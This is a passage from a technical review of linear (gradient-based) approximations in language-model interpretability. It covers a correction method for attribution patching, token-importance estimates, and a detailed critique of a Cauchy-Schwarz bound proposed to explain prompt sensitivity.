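In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) estimate the remainder without second derivatives. Each exact run reveals the error of one estimate and helps correct any other estimates with similar errors. Their method, *Guided-AP*, uses this in two ways.

On a single prompt, attribution patching's errors have the same sign for many components. To second order, each error is half the curvature along the patch, so the errors share a sign when the output curves the same way along most patches. Guided-AP measures the error on a small sample of components, drawn evenly from those with small, medium and large estimates, and adds the median error to every unmeasured estimate. It uses its remaining exact runs to patch the components with the largest estimates.

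The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. Suppose five unmeasured estimates have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, which total 0.58. Shifting the estimates by the median, 0.02, reduces the total to 0.50, while shifting them by the mean, 0.116, raises it to 0.77. The median was better in all nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tested. The sample also has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction increased the total error in eight of the nine combinations.

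On the neurons of Gemma 2 9B, Guided-AP with 256 exact runs per layer had lower error than using the same running time for exact checks of the largest estimates. Its error was 17 percent lower on the task with names, 26 percent lower on completing facts and 20 percent lower on matching verbs to their subjects. The exact checks already remove most of the error, so the 26 percent reduction was from roughly 1.6 to 1.2 percent of the total effect. On Qwen3-32B, the reductions were between 14 and 18 percent.

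The gains are much larger for average effects over many prompts. A component's error tends to be similar across prompts, so Guided-AP measures it on calibration prompts and adds the average error to the component's average estimate on new ones. For attention heads on factual completion, this reduced the error by 75 to 79 percent in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, without any exact runs on the new prompts. Using the calibration measurements as the average effects gave 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error. The gradient evidently captures much of how effects vary between prompts, even when its estimates are consistently off.

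This correction does not work for every task. It raised the error by 52 percent for Qwen2.5-7B on the task with names and had no clear benefit for subject-verb agreement. A likely reason is that the calibration runs measure the components with the largest estimates on each prompt. A component measured only when its estimate is unusually large may have a different average error on other prompts. The calibration also takes time, and Zhang and colleagues project that it saves time overall only after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

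### A smaller error when hidden states shrink

The plain linear estimate did much better in a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) want to shorten a model's written reasoning by removing the tokens that matter least to its answer. They measure a token's importance by how much the answer's log probability drops when the token's hidden state $h$ is set to zero, and they estimate this drop from the gradient to avoid a separate run for each token.

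To check the estimate, they multiplied one token's hidden state after one layer by $1-\varepsilon$ and left the rest of the model unchanged. The linear estimate of the drop in log probability is

$$\varepsilon\,\nabla_h \log p\cdot h.$$

In the median case, the true drop was within about 10 percent of this prediction. For whole hidden states, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 45 percent in Pythia-410M and 42 percent in GPT-2.

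The choice of model probably doesn't explain the gap, because Zhang and Wang also found a median error of 45.6 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B when they patched the output of a whole feedforward layer. The kind of component probably doesn't explain it either. An error of 10 percent would be unremarkable for attention heads, which have errors of about 4 to 7 percent, but Zhao and colleagues changed whole hidden states, which are among the hardest activations to approximate.

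The direction of the step is a better candidate explanation. Most language models rescale a hidden state to a standard length before the next layer uses it, so shrinking the vector without changing its direction leaves that layer's input almost unchanged. The effect comes mainly from later sums, where the smaller vector contributes less. Patching usually changes the vector's direction. Kramár and colleagues cite Nanda's observation that original and patched activations tend to have similar lengths but can point in quite different directions. This argument does not apply when $\varepsilon$ is close to 1, because almost nothing of the original vector is left.

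To leading order, the relative error is proportional to the length of the step, so an error of 45 percent for a full step would be about 9 percent for a fifth of that step. A result that combines small and large values of $\varepsilon$ can therefore look much better than one for complete replacements alone.

The largest part of the difference may come from how the papers summarise their errors. Zhao and colleagues report the median ratio of true to predicted change, in which overestimates and underestimates offset each other. If five ratios are 0.2, 0.6, 1.05, 1.4 and 1.8, their median is off by 5 percent, but the median absolute error is 40 percent. They also used only eight chains of reasoning and kept the quarter of token and layer combinations with the largest true effects, which leaves out the weak effects, where relative errors are often largest.

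Their ranking test suggests more scatter than the 10 percent figure does. When they selected the most important 30 percent of tokens, the linear estimate and the exact experiment agreed on 72 percent of them, compared with the 30 percent expected by chance.

Good agreement between estimated and true effects in one model also may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two in π0.5, a model that controls robots using camera images and written instructions, and finds a correlation of 0.089, which is not statistically significant. For directional changes to the input, the estimated effect was positive and the largest of any type of change, but the true effect was negative. For the other types, the estimates were reasonable in early layers and increasingly too small in later ones. In GPT-2, by contrast, Zhang and Wang found that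 the Hessian varied less along the step in later layers, where a patched activation has fewer layers left to pass through.

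## Rewording a prompt: a first-order bound for language models

Rewording a prompt changes many tokens at once and often the length of the text, whereas a token swap or a patched activation changes one place in a model's computation. Language models sometimes give different answers to two prompts that mean the same thing, which is called *prompt sensitivity*. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) try to explain it with the first-order approximation. They argue that a model's internal representations of equivalent prompts move further apart from layer to layer, which leaves no useful limit on how much the answer can change.

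### Deriving the bound

Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be a model's hidden states after some layer for two wordings of a question, and let $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. The remaining layers turn a hidden state $h$ into a probability $\pi(y\mid h)$ for the next token $y$, which is usually the letter of the correct answer. Taylor's theorem gives

$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1) - \log\pi(y\mid h_0) = \nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\cdot\Delta h + R(\Delta h).$$

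Liu and Chu drop the remainder and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

$$|\Delta\log\pi(y\mid h)| \le \|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\|_2\,\|\Delta h\|_2.$$

Liu and Chu reason that if the bound is close to zero, both wordings give the answer nearly the same probability. With a gradient norm of 0.05 and hidden states 70 apart, the bound is 3.5, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of 33. The expansion can start after any layer, so they compute the bound after each one and track how it changes through the model.

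This is the linear bound from the first section, applied to hidden states. It bounds only the linear estimate of the change, but Liu and Chu treat it as a bound on the true change.

### Distances that grow with depth

Liu and Chu tested 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters: three sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen1.5, and two of Llama 3.2. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets (ARC Challenge, CommonSenseQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA) and put every question into 12 templates that Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *ProSA* (2024). Some templates open by telling the model it is a helpful assistant, some put all the options on one line, and some end with "Answer:". For a few comparisons, they added 500 open-ended instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

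On ARC Challenge, the distance between Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states for different templates rose from close to 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient norm fell with depth, but not by enough to compensate, so the bound rose. The bound trended upward in every model and on every multiple-choice set.

Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, a 101-layer ResNet that they trained on CIFAR-10. Images of the same class moved closer together through the first three of its four stages and apart again in the last. The network classified better when the clusters in the third stage were tighter. They conclude that language models lack this clustering and disperse similar inputs instead.

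The two sets of distances are not comparable. Liu and Chu scaled the ResNet vectors to length 1, so no two of them could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means that they did not scale the language models' hidden states this way. If two hidden states 70 apart each have length 50, they are almost at right angles. If each has length 500, the angle between them is only 8 degrees. The distance between hidden states could therefore increase simply because the states get longer.

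A claim about clustering also needs a comparison with prompts that differ in meaning. Rewordings of one question could be 70 apart and still be much closer to each other than to other questions. Liu and Chu cite work by Xinbo Wu and Lav Varshney indicating that language models tend to cluster samples of the same task.

Longer vectors alone can't explain the rise in the bound. If every hidden state in a layer doubles in length but the model's output stays the same, distances double and gradients halve, so their product doesn't change. A change in vector length may also explain why, in some layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, the distance suddenly drops just as the gradient jumps.

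But the true change in log probability is the same whichever layer the expansion starts from. If the inequality held after every layer, the smallest bound would limit the change, however large the others were. A bound that rises with depth therefore doesn't explain why the answers differ.

A more ordinary explanation for the growing distance is how information moves through a transformer. A prompt of 100 tokens has 100 hidden states after each layer, but the formula contains only one vector. Liu and Chu do not specify its position, but it is presumably the last one, since the model uses that position to predict the next token. Two templates that both end in "Answer:" begin with the same embedding there. The attention layers then bring in information from the earlier tokens, which differ between the templates, and the two vectors move apart. This would happen even in a model whose answers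 hardly depended on wording.

### Which edits move the hidden state most

To find out which changes are riskiest, Liu and Chu edited one prompt in seven ways and measured how far each edit moved the hidden state. Every edit starts from the same prompt and therefore has the same gradient, so the bound is proportional to the distance moved.

Typos moved the hidden state more than formatting slips such as extra spaces or stray capitals, and formatting slips moved it more than paraphrases that replaced one to three words. This order held in most combinations of model and dataset. Liu and Chu attribute it to typos breaking a word into different tokens, while paraphrases leave most tokens unchanged. Moving the answering instruction from the end of the prompt to the beginning had a larger effect than dropping one word and adding another.

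The position of the replaced word had a less consistent effect. In Pythia, replacing a word in the second half of the template always moved the hidden state more than replacing one in the first half. The same was true of the two smaller Qwen1.5 models but not the 4-billion-parameter one, and GPT-2 showed no clear pattern.

Liu and Chu contradict themselves on whether replacing words or shifting tokens out of alignment moves the hidden state more. In the main text, they report that misalignment does, based on Qwen1.5 4B and ARC Challenge. In the appendix, which covers all models and datasets, they report that word replacement does "in all cases", yet they write that the results agree with the main text. One of the two statements must be wrong, so someone writing prompts can't rely on either.

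These comparisons also measure only how far the hidden state moves. A typo that moves it far might barely affect the answer, for instance if later layers recover the intended word.

### Close in meaning, far apart as vectors

Liu and Chu justify dropping the remainder by arguing that the two prompts are close in meaning. Taylor's theorem instead requires the vectors to be close, and Liu and Chu measure distances that grow to about 70. A distance large enough to explain the model's sensitivity is too large for the remainder to be neglected, unless the function is nearly linear over that range.

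The final softmax alone can violate the inequality. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the correct answer's margin is a linear function of the last hidden state, and a rewording moves this state directly against the gradient. If the margin falls from 2.94 to −1, the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.95 to 0.27 and its log probability drops by 1.26.

The slope of the log probability at the first wording is 0.05, so the linear estimate is a drop of $0.05 \times 3.94 = 0.20$. Because the step lies along the gradient, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound is also 0.20. This is less than a sixth of the true change, so the bound fails. Expanding around the second wording gives a slope of 0.73 and a bound of 2.88, which holds but is more than twice the true change. When the model is confident under the first wording, the bound computed there can be small even though the true change is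 large.

Liu and Chu acknowledge that language models are highly complex functions and that a linear approximation may introduce errors. They propose adding second-order terms from the Hessian to get "more precise and faithful bounds". They also note that they study only the log probability of one next token, rather than the whole distribution or a longer answer.

### Cauchy-Schwarz in thousands of dimensions

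Even where the remainder is negligible, the bound can be much larger than the linear estimate. The estimate is the bound multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and $\Delta h$, and in a high-dimensional space unrelated directions are almost at right angles. For two random directions in $D$ dimensions, the average size of the cosine is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi D}}.$$

Llama 3.2 3B has hidden states with 3,072 coordinates, so the average linear estimate is 0.0144 times the bound, which makes the bound about 70 times the estimate. With only two coordinates, as in the toy classifier, the bound would be about 1.6 times the estimate. In the earlier example with a bound of 3.5, a typical linear estimate would be 0.05, which corresponds to a 5 percent change in the answer's probability, compared with the 33-fold change the bound allows.

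An attacker using FGSM chooses the perturbation that attains the linear bound. Someone rewording a prompt does not look at the gradient, so we have no reason to expect the change to line up with it. The two directions may still be somewhat related, and a few large coordinates can dominate a hidden state, so the real factor could be well below 70. Calculating the factor requires no further model runs, because the linear estimate is the dot product of the two vectors whose norms Liu and Chu already multiply.

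When Liu and Chu replaced the correct answer with a random digit as the target token, the bound was higher, but the measured change in log probability was much smaller. They attribute the small change to the low probability the model gives to tokens that are not answer options. This would explain a small change in probability but not in log probability, because log probability falls by 2.3 whether the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.05 or from 0.0001 to 0.00001.

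Softmax saturation can explain the higher bound, because it shrinks the gradient for a token with probability near 1 but not for an unlikely one.

A model can also change a great deal internally without changing its answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, masked different combinations of words in multiple-choice questions and calculated how much each combination contributed to the log odds of the correct answer. They then changed the template slightly and repeated the calculation. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of the important contributions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. A product of two norms can't detect large internal changes that cancel out.

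### Copying one prompt's hidden state into the other

Liu and Chu's most direct evidence is an experiment much like activation patching. They ran a model on one wording and, after a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the one from the other wording, so the distance between the two hidden states there was zero. For Qwen1.5 4B on ARC Challenge, they measured how far the answer's log probability still was from its value under the other wording.

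| Layer where the hidden state was replaced | Mean difference in log probability | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | |
| One quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 33% |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 57% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 71% |

The difference shrank at every depth in all 11 models and on all four multiple-choice sets, and later replacements always reduced it more. Liu and Chu conclude that the distance between hidden states causes prompt sensitivity.

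The remaining differences are more informative than the reductions, because they imply that Liu and Chu replaced the hidden states at only some token positions, most likely just the last. If they had replaced the states at every position, the later layers would have received exactly the same input in both runs, and the difference would have been zero. With only some replaced, information about the original wording could still reach the later layers from the other positions.

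This also explains why later replacements work better. The model can take less information from the original prompt when fewer layers remain. After the final layer it can take none, so copying the last position's hidden state there would reduce the difference to zero in any transformer, whether or not the linear estimate is accurate.

The experiment is in fact a counterexample to the bound as Liu and Chu apply it. Once the two hidden states are equal, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, yet mean differences of 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73 remain. This failure has nothing to do with curvature. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the hidden state at position $i$, a complete linear estimate would be

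$$\sum_i g_i\cdot\Delta h_i,$$

and the single-vector formula leaves out all but one of these terms. Adding them is difficult when the prompts differ in length, because their positions no longer correspond.

Copying the state a quarter of the way through the model removes a third of the difference, so the state already carries that much of the wording's effect by then. But copying replaces the whole vector, including its direction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of content.

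### Agreement with a benchmark score

Liu and Chu also compared their bound with the *PromptSensiScore* of Zhuo and colleagues, which measures how often a model's correctness depends on the template. For each question, the score is the share of template pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. A model that is right on a question under nine of the 12 templates and wrong under three has $9 \times 3 = 27$ such pairs out of 66, for a score of 0.41. The final score is the average over all questions. A model scores zero if it is always wrong or always right.

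Within each model family, a higher average bound went with a higher score. Liu and Chu call the correlation strong, but they give no coefficient in the text, and each family has only two or three models. The Llama family has two, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The models in a family also differ in size, which could affect the bound and the score separately.

Confidence could have the same effect. Zhuo and colleagues found that more confident models were less sensitive to the prompt template, and a confident model also has a small gradient when its answer is correct.

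Some of the templates are arguably not equivalent. Several end after the last answer option, without "Answer:" or an instruction to reply with a letter, so a model might reasonably continue with something else, such as an explanation. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) finds that such minimal prompts affect how well a simple classifier can read the correct label from a model's hidden states, especially for multiple-choice questions. Part of the distance that Liu and Chu measure may therefore come from differences in meaning between the prompts.

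This matters for interpreting another of their findings, that in nine of the 11 models the template explains more of the variation in logits than the question does. If leaving out "Answer:" lowers the logits of A, B, C and D by the same amount, the template accounts for a lot of variation without changing which option ranks first.

The way researchers score answers can also exaggerate prompt sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) evaluated seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma 2 on ARC Challenge by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model read the full answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

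Liu and Chu measure the log probability of one answer token, which is close to the kind of measure that Hua and colleagues found unreliable. But better scoring does not eliminate sensitivity to wording. When people checked a sample of answers from six benchmarks, correctness varied across the 12 prompt templates for 27 percent of questions.

### Predicting the effect of different examples

Related work uses the linear estimate itself and reports its error. Prompts often include a few solved examples, and the choice of examples affects accuracy, but testing every combination would require far too many runs. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that runs the model on one reference prompt and computes the gradient of its output with respect to the embeddings of the whole prompt. The linear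 estimate predicts the output for any other set of examples. To choose examples, the method estimates the loss for hundreds of random sets, scores each example by the average loss of the sets that contain it, and keeps the examples with the lowest scores.

The table gives their errors on SST-2, a set of film reviews that the model must label positive or negative. Distance is relative to the length of the reference embedding.

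| Model | Reported error, distance 15–20% | Reported error, distance 35–40% | Square root of the error at 35–40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.16% | 0.96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.21% | 1.40% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68% | 5.2% | 23% |
| Llama-13B | 0.06% | 0.37% | 6% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.06% | 0.30% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise these errors as below 1 percent, but some models exceed that at the larger distances. They also report the *square* of the relative error, so 1 percent means the estimate is typically off by about 10 percent. The last column gives the square root of the reported figure.

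The errors are measured relative to the output, but studying prompt sensitivity requires knowing how well the estimate predicts the change in output. If the output rises from 5 to 5.5, an estimate of no change has a squared relative error of 0.8 percent, which would count as accurate here. Zhang and colleagues do not report how accurate a no-change estimate would be. It could do well on these tasks, since reordering the examples changed the loss very little and giving them random labels left the final accuracy the same.

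The estimates must contain some information, however, because an estimate of no change would give every example the same score. With DeepSeek-7B, using the chosen examples instead of random ones raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 76.9 to 91.6 percent on SST-2 and from 55.3 to 76.6 percent on lines of poetry. One version of the method needed 37.7 times less computation than running the model on every candidate set. Averaging over many sets and several reference prompts also lets errors cancel, which can't happen with a prediction for one pair of prompts.

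Zhang and colleagues' setting is easier than Liu and Chu's in several ways. They pad all prompts to the same length, so positions correspond, and their gradient covers every position. They estimate a logit, which avoids saturation in the final softmax. Their steps are fairly short. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles would be 141 percent apart, so a distance of 40 percent means the prompts had a lot in common, perhaps including padding. Zhang and colleagues warn that the errors can be high when the set of examples is small, and a reworded multiple-choice question contains no examples.

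### How to test the prompt bound

Testing the inequality requires the true change in log probability, the linear estimate and the bound for each pair of prompts. Liu and Chu already compute the true change and the bound. Their 12 templates give 66 pairs per question, or 33,000 for each set of 500 questions. The share of pairs in which the true change exceeds the bound would show how often the inequality fails. Subtracting the linear estimate from the true change would give the remainder, and the ratio of the bound to the estimate would show the factor by which Cauchy-Schwarz enlarges the estimate.

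The final layer is the simplest place to start because the next token depends only on the last position's hidden state there, so the formula is missing no terms. For earlier layers, the two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that the estimate can include every position. A useful baseline is the error of predicting no change.

It would also help to know where between the two prompts the estimate fails. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) offer a method in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token. After the first layer, they moved the last position's hidden state in small steps from one prompt's value to the other's, and measured how far the model's final hidden state moved.

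In Qwen2-0.5B, the distance grew almost linearly for similar prompts, such as two that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". For dissimilar prompts, it stayed nearly flat, jumped and then flattened again. A linear estimate made on a flat stretch would miss the jump, as it does for the saturated attention head in the previous section.

This partly supports using the linear estimate on close rewordings in small models. The support is weaker for larger models, because Janiak and colleagues found that as models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jumps became sharper, and similar and dissimilar prompts behaved more alike.

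Even if the bound never failed in such a test, that would show only that it held for the tested prompts. As in Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate, a guarantee would require the largest gradient norm anywhere on the line between the two prompts' hidden states, and those states would have to include every position that the later layers read. Sampling gradients along the line would be a practical check, but as with CLEVER, it could miss the point where the gradient norm is largest.
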